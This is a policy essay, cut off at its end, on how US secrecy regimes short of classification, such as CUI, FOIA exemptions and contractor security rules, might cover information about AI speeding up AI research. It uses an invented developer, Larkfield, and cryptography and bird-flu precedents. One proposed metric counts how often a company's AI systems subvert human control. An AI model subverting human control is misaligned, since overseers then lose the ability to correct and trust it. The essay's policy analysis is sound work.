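# Controls short of classification for information about AI research acceleration

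## What the information is and what classification would do to it

AI research acceleration is the speeding up of AI research and development by AI systems that do part of the work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze results, and the resulting models help build the next ones. Rivals and foreign states have reason to want to know how far this has gone, and so do governments and the public, since a sharp speed-up would leave them less time to prepare for more capable systems.

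The United States classifies government information to keep it from foreign states. An official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and only cleared people who need it may read it. Less familiar legal controls fall between classification and open publication. They include markings for sensitive unclassified documents, export rules, the confidentiality rules of bank supervisors, and arrangements for companies to share warnings privately. Any of these might in principle cover information about AI research acceleration.

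### How anyone measures it

AI research includes coming up with ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how much of this work AI does and what effects follow. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are not enough to measure this. Most of the relevant ones test software engineering but not the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and a high score doesn't show how much faster a team would work when using the model on a real codebase. Evidence of acceleration therefore has to come from inside the companies, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also argues.

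Chan and colleagues propose that a company measure how its researchers spend their time, how it divides its computing power, what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than staff, how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often its AI systems subvert human control. No single metric tracks acceleration well, so they want several read together. If AI takes on more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone.

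Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly disclosed the most. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. The research figure is an index that rates tasks from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

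Anthropic also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose research tasks follow one another, and Claude cuts the time for 26 percent of the work to zero while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then takes 74 percent of the old time, so research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require cutting the total time in half. This example is not an estimate of Anthropic's real speed, since Claude presumably saves time on much of the other work too, and a shortage of computing power may hold everything back. But it shows that a reader who knows only the share of tasks or only the rate of progress can easily misjudge the other.

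The numbers are also uncertain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluator's critique of an earlier Anthropic risk report, points to the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also faults Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that research accelerates substantially before anyone has fully automated it.

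Companies publish all this by choice. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) call the releases "patchy" in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that companies often lack the incentive to collect the data, that the data they do collect may be sensitive, and that they may select what they share to support a story that attracts investment.

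### An invented report in three layers

Arguments about whether "AI progress data" is too sensitive to publish tend to go wrong because the phrase lumps together very different things. An invented example helps to separate them. Larkfield, an imaginary AI developer, writes a quarterly report on its own research acceleration, with three layers:

- The **headline measure**: AI systems led 30 percent of Larkfield's research tasks, and research ran 1.4 times as fast as it would have without them.
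- The **supporting data**: 5,000 sampled tasks, the rating each one received, the definitions behind the ratings, the hours and computing power each task used, and the staff survey.
- The **technical method**: a new training technique that lets Larkfield's agents run experiments for days without supervision, with the code.

A thief would target the technical method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Larkfield's technique is plainly one. The study reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a one-year lead in methods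 is worth roughly as much as tripling the number of chips.

They compare this with the theft of model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method provides no model but can be applied to every model the thief trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before publication could have improved each later generation of their own models.

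A thief needs enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use a stolen method. A state with a large AI industry has these, while a small criminal group probably doesn't but could sell the method to someone who does. Valuable ideas are hard to protect because they are often small. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an insight on the scale of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights to protect.

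The supporting data is the difficult layer, because detailed results may reveal more than their author intended. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from published benchmark results, or from its outputs and response times. Toner and colleagues add that the details of how a company fits its models into its research workflow could matter to its competitive advantage. Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If Larkfield did the same, anyone checking whether 30 percent of the tasks deserved their rating would have to read the task descriptions, some of which would disclose the technical method. Larkfield could remove those descriptions, but the more it removed, the less anyone could check.

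The headline measure gives a rival almost nothing to copy. It does reveal that a gain of a certain size is possible and that Larkfield has achieved it, which might persuade a foreign government to spend more or to spy on Larkfield. That is useful to an adversary, but it is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the one RAND describes. RAND's analysis concerns know-how, so it doesn't provide a stronger reason to keep the measure secret.

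### What classification does, step by step

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, one of which, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", is broad enough to cover AI research. The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected harm, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

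The order also requires that the information be owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. Larkfield wrote its report with its own staff and money, so the order does not cover it, however alarming its contents. That would change if Larkfield did the research under a government contract that required secrecy. An agency that receives the report could also classify its own staff's analysis of it. But the order defines control as the *originating agency's* power to regulate access, so it is hard to see how sending the government a copy would allow it to classify the original in Larkfield's files.

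The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This protection is limited, because a training technique for a commercial product is hardly basic research, and an official who thought AI research acceleration was dangerous would say that the link to national security is clear.

Classification bars most people from the information it covers. A reader needs a favorable eligibility decision (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information for official work. Eligibility ordinarily requires United States citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers. University researchers, journalists and most outside evaluators would lose access as well. The milder regimes have to be tested one by one to see how much oversight they preserve by comparison.

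One American statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, restricts information even if the government does not own it. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition does not require that the government produce the data, and the government has long read it to cover a private person's own work from the moment it exists, a doctrine nicknamed "born secret". No comparable statute exists for AI. Congress would have to pass one, and the courts, which have seldom tested secrecy for privately generated information, would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows it.

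### How much to publish

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length on the harms of too much government secrecy, argues for tighter secrecy. He argues that AI companies are strategic sites that foreign intelligence services already target, and that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state. Security also takes years to build, while models improve in months. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, he would require transparency but have the state enforce secrecy for weights, novel algorithms and architectures. For the highest-risk models, he wants cleared staff, government-audited data centers and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

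In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued for publication. It wants companies to share, among other things, how much work they delegate to AI, how often people review that work, and how they divide their computing power. It considers the security concerns manageable because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level technical measures. It argues that the public interest in disclosing particular companies' activities outweighs commercial sensitivity. IFP would exempt some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. It would not legally require companies to publish progress measures, but it does want legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

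Toner and colleagues present options without choosing among them, because participants in their workshop disagreed about what should be mandatory and what should be public. One option is to give the government detailed reports and everybody else general ones. They also record an objection to legal mandates. Companies already tell agencies a good deal informally, and they could stop if a strict duty to disclose left their lawyers to decide what to share. Chan and colleagues similarly say that companies might share sensitive metrics only with auditors or key officials. They suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems, perhaps ones that produce industry-wide totals.

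Some AI forecasters propose letting the public immediately see almost all the algorithms, code and experiments of the leading projects, while model weights and some training data stay locked in data centers. They argue that regulators otherwise depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate, and that a company has less reason to race for an algorithm it will have to share. They accept that secret projects elsewhere would get the algorithms too. They recommend the scheme only alongside an agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of development.

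On Larkfield's report, these camps disagree less than they seem to. The items Arnold lists for state secrecy are weights and technical methods, and IFP would withhold some of the same methods. Neither gives a reason to hide the headline measure. The camps mainly disagree about how much of the supporting data outsiders need and whether anyone can release it without revealing the method.

### What happens once the government holds a copy

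Any report that Larkfield files with a federal agency is subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that gives any person a right to request agency records. FOIA does not cover a company's own files, but a competitor or a reporter could request a report that Larkfield had filed with the Commerce Department. The department must release the report unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or permits agencies to withhold, which is why so many reporting laws contain a confidentiality clause. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company relying on this exemption has had to show at least that it customarily and actually keeps the information private. Larkfield's technical method would very likely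 qualify and its supporting data probably would, but a headline measure that it had already put on its website would not.

A FOIA exemption lets an agency decline a request for information, but does not by itself prohibit anyone from disclosing it. Rules that do prohibit disclosure come in two kinds, which debates about "controlling" AI information often confuse. A *restriction on the originator* stops Larkfield from disclosing its own report. A *duty on the recipient* stops the agency, or anyone else who receives the report, from passing it on, but leaves Larkfield free to publish all of it. Such a duty addresses the risk that a careless official will leak the technical method, but not the risk that Larkfield will publish it.

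The same questions therefore apply to every regime between classification and openness. Does it cover the headline measure, the supporting data or only the technical method? Does it bind the company, the recipient or both? Who may still see the information, and can any of them tell whether the headline measure is true? How does the control end? Under Executive Order 13526, the official who classifies information sets a date or event for its declassification when making the decision. If the official can't settle on an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, or up to twenty-five for more sensitive material. By comparison, Anthropic's index went from almost nothing to 26 percent in about six months.

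## Controlled Unclassified Information

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the federal government's common system for marking and handling sensitive but unclassified information. It covers everything from personal records to trade secrets, which makes it the broadest regime between classification and openness. If Larkfield sent its quarterly report to the Commerce Department, and an official there thought it too sensitive to share freely, the official would probably mark it as CUI. The marking would bind the department's staff, but one clause in the definition of CUI would leave Larkfield free to publish the whole report.

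### The markings it replaced

For decades, federal agencies invented their own labels, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Limited Official Use", for documents that they could not classify but did not want to circulate freely. These labels were collectively called "sensitive but unclassified". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress wanted to know why agencies had such trouble sharing information, and the labels were part of the reason.

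The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 26 of them. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) found 56 labels, 16 of which belonged to a single agency. Thirteen agencies used For Official Use Only, a label with no prescribed criteria. Agencies sometimes labeled similar information differently and used similar labels for very different information. Most agencies did not limit which employees could apply a label and had no policy for training them or reviewing their decisions.

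Three years later, the Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information (2009), led by the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, looked at the whole executive branch. It seems that nobody had a complete count of the markings or regimes in use. The task force reported over 100 markings and at least 130 labeling or handling regimes, though its summary gives the number of regimes as "over 107". An appendix listed some of the markings. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group, counted 117 in that partial list (*New Framework Proposed for "Sensitive" Govt Info*, 2009).

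The labels kept information from people who needed it. A local police official who received a federal document marked "sensitive", with no instructions, might hesitate to show it to other officers. Some federal staff mistook a marking for a legal ground to withhold a document from the public, Congress or the courts. The markings also didn't reliably indicate sensitive contents. After the United States Capitol Police accidentally disclosed papers marked "law enforcement sensitive", a police spokeswoman explained that the marking was standard practice and didn't necessarily mean that the information was sensitive (FAS, 2009).

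President Bush had introduced the term CUI in May 2008, for terrorism-related information only. Eleven of the task force's twelve member agencies wanted to extend it to all sensitive unclassified information, but the State Department objected that this would dilute the focus on terrorism. President Obama sided with the majority in Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), which he signed on November 4, 2010. The order made the CUI categories the only labels agencies may use to control unclassified information and put the National Archives in charge. Officials must not designate information as CUI if they have significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

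The order was also stricter than the task force's proposal, which would have let agencies justify a control by their own policy. FAS called that definition "disturbingly lax" because agencies could go on improvising. The order instead requires controls to be based on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy.

### From legal authority to decontrol

The National Archives issued the detailed rule, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in September 2016. It appears in Part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations and sets out a sequence that starts with legal authority.

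An agency can designate information as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits the agency to control it. The permission can be indirect, as in a statute that says an agency "may" withhold certain reports or one that exempts them from a disclosure requirement. An agency head's general power to make decisions and assess risks does not count, so the Secretary of Commerce could not make AI progress data CUI simply by concluding that it was dangerous.

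The information must also fit a category in the CUI registry, a public list that the Archives opened in November 2011, according to the National Coalition for History. Each entry cites its legal basis. The Archives approves the categories through its Information Security Oversight Office. Under the executive order, the office may settle conflicts between categories and choose the markings, but it may not reject information that meets the legal test.

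The official who designates a document as CUI marks it "CONTROLLED" or "CUI" and names the designating agency on the first page. The rule encourages but does not require officials to mark each portion separately. In Larkfield's report, portion marks would allow the sentence stating that AI led 30 percent of research tasks to stay uncontrolled while the task descriptions carried the marking. Without them, the same banner would appear on the 30 percent figure and the training code.

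Anyone who holds CUI must take reasonable precautions, such as preventing unauthorized people from overhearing discussions of it and keeping it behind at least one physical barrier when it is outside a controlled area. Access requires a "lawful Government purpose", meaning any activity within the government's legal authority. The general rule does not require a security clearance or citizenship. If the Commerce Department asked a foreign researcher to check Larkfield's supporting data, she could therefore read it unless the underlying law or one of the registry's approved dissemination limits barred her. A journalist working on a story would ordinarily not have a lawful Government purpose.

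CUI has two levels of control. CUI Basic is the default, for information that an authority protects without specifying handling controls. CUI Specified applies where the authority sets its own handling controls, which may be stricter than the default or just different. Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, two nuclear categories with their own statutes, are CUI Specified.

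Agencies should end control as soon as practicable once information no longer needs it. Where feasible, they must state an end date or event in advance, and after that a holder can treat the information as decontrolled without asking anyone. This would suit figures on AI research acceleration, which become outdated within months. But the rule has no general default like the ten years for classified information, although the task force had recommended a ten-year life cycle. If nobody at the Commerce Department sets a date or revisits the question, the control continues. A leak does not end control. Decontrol doesn't authorize public release, so an agency can still withhold information that it has officially decontrolled, an oddity that FAS pointed out in 2009.

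### Larkfield's copy and the government's copy

The Code of Federal Regulations defines CUI as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for it, if an authority requires or permits controls on it. The definition excludes "information a non-executive branch entity possesses and maintains in its own systems" unless the information came from an agency or the entity created or held it for one.

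Larkfield's quarterly report falls within the exclusion because Larkfield wrote it for its own managers and keeps it on its own servers. The exclusion applies however sensitive the contents are, and an official could not change that by sending Larkfield a letter declaring the report CUI. Part 2002 applies to companies only through contracts, grants, licenses and other agreements in which they accept its terms.

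Suppose Larkfield voluntarily sends the Commerce Department a copy of its report. The government now possesses the information in that copy, so the department must mark and protect it if some legal authority supports controlling it. That duty applies only to the department. Larkfield did not get the original from an agency or write it for one, so the company could still publish the whole report, including the technical method.

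Suppose the department's staff write an analysis comparing Larkfield with its rivals and send it to the company. Because this document came from an agency, Larkfield must handle it as CUI if it has signed an information-sharing agreement. If the department's mission required it to share the analysis before it could get an agreement, under Part 2002 the department could only tell Larkfield that the government "strongly encourages" protection.

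If the Defense Department contracts with Larkfield to measure how much AI agents speed up research on military software, Larkfield creates the results for an agency. If an authority covers those results, they are CUI from the start, and the contract can stop Larkfield from publishing them. In this case CUI does restrict the originator, but only because Larkfield agreed to the contract.

Even then, the contract would not turn Larkfield's own quarterly report into CUI. But under the rule, restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document counts as re-use, so an analyst who copied a contract result into the quarterly report would put a controlled passage in an otherwise uncontrolled document. Larkfield would therefore want to keep separate records for the two projects from the first day.

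### What a contractor has to secure

When agencies set security requirements for CUI on a contractor's own systems, they must generally use NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They may not require the contractor to protect those systems as if they were the government's. The standard is designed for "moderate" confidentiality, and an agency that wants more for CUI Basic needs the contractor's agreement.

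The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, built the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to verify that its contractors follow the standard. The program became final in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). In Phase I, contractors assess themselves. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have required an outside assessor to examine contractors that handle CUI. On July 13, the department announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending Phase II.

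The pause does not lift the security requirements. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department still enforces Revision 2 of the standard through self-assessments and evaluations by government staff. The department's request for comments on the program drew more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and over half supported the pause. Many complaints concerned the cost to small businesses, but contractors also objected that agencies mark CUI inconsistently, a problem that an executive order issued sixteen years earlier was meant to fix.

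The department formalized the pause on September 3, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the program had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. Outside defense, a proposed procurement rule that would extend NIST SP 800-171 across the government was still pending, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC*.

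Under a contract, these rules would give Larkfield's supporting data reasonable protection against ordinary theft. They seem weak for the technical method, because a self-assessed standard set at "moderate" does little to address Arnold's worry about foreign intelligence services.

The same requirements apply to anyone the government hires to check the numbers, so a university laboratory with a Defense Department contract to audit acceleration data would have to secure its systems. Universities already find this hard. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the department for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). A laboratory handling CUI avoids the clearance process, but it may still need to buy new computers and hire security staff before it can open the data.

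### Finding a category

The existing category for proprietary business information best fits the copy that Larkfield sends to the Commerce Department. The general categories that the Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information described in 2009 already included "Business Proprietary." The obvious legal authority is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets and certain other confidential business information without legal authorization. The department could not rely on FOIA's Exemption 4 instead, because Part 2002 forbids agencies to cite FOIA as the authority for a CUI control.

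This category would protect roughly what Exemption 4 does, so it would not protect a headline measure that Larkfield had already published. "Export Controlled" was also on the 2009 list and might cover the method, if export rules apply to it.

The proprietary category exists to protect Larkfield's interests. If Larkfield consented to release, officials could no longer use the category to withhold the data, even if they feared that a foreign government would study it. The category is also a poor fit for estimates that government staff produce themselves, such as how fast the whole industry's research is accelerating, because a total that reveals no company's secrets is not proprietary information.

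An agency that wanted to control such an estimate for security reasons would need a new authority. Congress could pass a statute requiring AI developers to report their acceleration data and permitting the government to withhold it. The Archives would then have to accept the information into the CUI registry. The same statute could support withholding under FOIA's Exemption 3 if it expressly cited that exemption, as laws passed since October 2009 must. An agency with the necessary rulemaking power could instead create a CUI authority by regulation, but a regulation alone doesn't satisfy Exemption 3, so the agency might still have to release a properly marked document in response to a FOIA request.

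Either route could usefully distinguish between layers of information. A statute might protect task records and methods while requiring the government to publish industry-wide totals. If it instead covered "information relating to AI research acceleration", officials would have authority to mark everything, including the headline measure. In either case, a new category would not cover Larkfield's original copy. To control that, Congress would have to restrict the company directly.

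### Did the system reduce secrecy?

The first version of CUI worried Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy at FAS for many years. In *Reducing Controls on Unclassified Information*, Aftergood (2008) warned that CUI could become the equivalent of a fourth level of classification. The public would then see only what an official had specifically approved for release, and even embargoed press releases might fall under formal control. He wanted Congress to balance the new system with requirements to publish more unclassified records.

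The 2010 order met some of these concerns. Aftergood noted at the time that it prohibited improvised markings and required outside approval and oversight of what replaced them. The Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information* reported that many openness advocates praised the order.

FAS's *A Bumpy Road for Controlled Unclassified Information* describes a 2017 white paper in which Harry Cooper, a former classification official at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), argued that the CUI system would increase secrecy. Agencies had proposed more than 2,200 categories and subcategories, of which about 129 survived, based on more than 400 laws and regulations. Before CUI, officials reviewing a FOIA request often missed the obscure laws that might block release. Cooper predicted that CUI markings would point them to those laws, so they would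 invoke Exemption 3 more often.

Mark Bradley, who then directed the Archives office that runs the program, replied that CUI categories are not FOIA exemptions and that agencies may not base FOIA decisions on the markings. He expected the program to increase transparency because it excluded unauthorized controls and made the rest public. Some agencies had wanted to keep the registry secret, and his office had refused. Meanwhile, the CIA and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense objected to the program, citing unclear governance, gaps in coverage, costs that might run to billions of dollars, and complicated markings on documents that mixed CUI with classified information.

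Bradley was right about the rule, but Cooper's argument does not depend on anyone breaking it. A reviewer can decline to treat the marking as a reason for withholding and still use it to find a statute that justifies withholding. The effect may be smaller than Cooper expected, because category markings are mandatory only for CUI Specified, and a reviewer can't tell from a document marked only "CUI" which law to look up. Some of the extra withholding would also be correct, since a statute that forbids disclosure applies whether or not the reviewer has heard of it. Cooper was also making a forecast, when several of the largest agencies had yet to adopt the system.

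If a reporter files a FOIA request for the Commerce Department's copy of Larkfield's report, which has "CUI" on every page, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the department to decide what to release from the contents and the statutory exemptions. The reporter should therefore get the same pages as if the copy had no marking. The regulations also leave whistleblower protections unchanged, and the department needs no written agreement before it gives CUI to Congress, a court or GAO.

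A release under FOIA doesn't automatically end the control, however. Part 2002 is not meant to bind people who obtain records through FOIA, so the reporter could print whatever the department released, but the department's own staff might still have to keep their copies locked up.

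## Earlier attempts to restrict unclassified research in cryptography and virology

The CUI rules do not cover Larkfield's own copy, so officials who wanted the company to keep its technical method secret would have to persuade it, bargain with it or find another law. Governments have tried all three with university scientists. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sought a say in what academics published about encryption. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to cut the methods from papers on bird flu.

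### The NSA and the cryptographers

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium that included papers on powerful new encryption schemes. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to warn the society that the talks could expose it and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) recounts that the IEEE went ahead, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

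George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and a foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and warned him that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received a secrecy order. After public protests, the office lifted both orders in 1978.

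The Seattle order is the closest precedent for Larkfield, because it stopped people with a commercial product from disclosing their own work. But the order followed from their patent application, and a company that keeps a training technique as a trade secret doesn't file one.

The NSA could also influence research through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, had agreed to send it cryptography proposals for comment, on the condition that the NSA explain any objection. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested that the two talk to the NSA about funding instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes how the dispute made the front page of the *New York Times* that August.

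The NSF funded both researchers itself. Adleman's grant required him to let the NSF review any results that might need classification, and to delay publication for up to 60 days during the review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

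The NSA had serious reasons to worry that published research might give foreign governments codes the agency couldn't break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. American encryption equipment also stayed in service for decades, and new theoretical work could shorten its useful life. But businesses increasingly needed strong encryption to protect their electronic records, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

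In 1980 the American Council on Education, a higher education association, created the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, but rejected the idea. They had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

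Under the system they recommended, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would promptly return it with any requests for changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the outcome. Davida, the only dissenter in the group, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that voluntary review might be a first step toward compulsory review.

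By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, and everyone involved was satisfied with how both were resolved. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had written a truly dangerous paper and refused to cooperate. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, particularly as more researchers entered the field. Voluntary review also didn't end the conflict, and in the 1990s researchers went to court over export rules that restricted the publication of encryption code.

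Wallerstein also points to conditions that other fields lacked. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge the papers, few of which caused trouble.

### The Corson panel and the 1985 directive

In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, looked at controls on university research more generally. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was using open American science to improve its weapons. The National Academies panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted and that the government should classify a rare few projects. A few others might need limited controls short of classification. This "gray area" covered only technologies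 that met all of four criteria:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it had equally secure controls.

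For government-funded research in the gray area, a written agreement could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part directly. It could also require researchers to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency at the same time as to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but no power to order them. The panel wanted agencies to keep a regular count of these restrictions, and it opposed using export rules to control gray-area research. It thought the cryptographers' voluntary system was unlikely to suit other fields.

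Larkfield's technique for running agents unsupervised for days would easily meet the first criterion. It would probably meet the second, since a training method is a production technique with civilian and military uses. If China is substituted for the Soviet Union, meeting the third would require evidence of a near-term military gain, and the technique would fail the fourth if a Chinese developer already had it. The figure of 30 percent wouldn't qualify because it isn't a technology.

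The White House initially seemed interested in a middle tier. Its *NSSD 14-82* (1982) ordered a review that was supposed to lead to a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. President Reagan rejected that approach when he signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It made classification the means of control for federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Agencies had to decide whether a project needed classification before they funded it. If they didn't classify the research, they could not restrict it "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

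*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved but warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive's exception for statutes leaves room for export laws, although the export rules have their own exclusion for fundamental research.

NSDD-189 justifies openness by saying that American science, and with it the country's economic and physical security, depends on the free exchange of ideas. There is also a good argument for having no controls between openness and classification. An official who classifies research has to identify the harm, and a university that learns the terms in advance can turn the project down. Officials can apply a vaguer label such as "sensitive" with much less justification, which helps explain why such labels multiplied before CUI. Without intermediate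 controls, however, an official who needs to withhold only a few pages may have to choose between classifying too much and releasing everything.

The argument depends on the government being able to classify the research if it needs to. It usually can for work it funds, but not for Larkfield's own report. If classification is the only permissible control and the government can't use it, Larkfield can publish anything. But NSDD-189 doesn't give Larkfield this freedom, because it applies to federally funded work and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Congress could restrict AI companies' technical methods without contradicting the directive.

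### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to the congressional report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea 2012). Almost all of those infected had caught the virus from poultry. With American government funding, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam separately produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*.

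The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the Department of Health and Human Services, reviewed the papers in the fall of 2011. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The department endorsed the recommendation but had no authority over the journals, even though it had funded the research. The journals held the papers back voluntarily.

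The board also wanted the government to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do this. A WHO expert group warned in February 2012 that national laws and international agreements complicated the plan. One agreement linked access to flu virus samples to sharing the benefits of research on them, so countries that supplied samples might stop if the United States withheld results. Board member Michael Imperiale later said the board had faced an all-or-nothing choice, which was a major reason it changed its mind, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

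The redactions also made it legally harder to send the rest of the research abroad. Export controls normally exempt basic research if the researchers share their findings freely. CIDRAP News reported that once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to remove details, their papers no longer counted as freely shared, and American and Dutch export controls took effect.

At the end of March 2012, the board reversed itself, unanimously supporting full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and voting 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers didn't appear to enable near-term misuse, that the data might help health officials monitor the virus, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. The failure to arrange limited access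 can't fully explain the reversal, because the board also had new evidence and revised papers. The whole board still wanted the government to create a system of controlled access before the next case.

### The Dutch license

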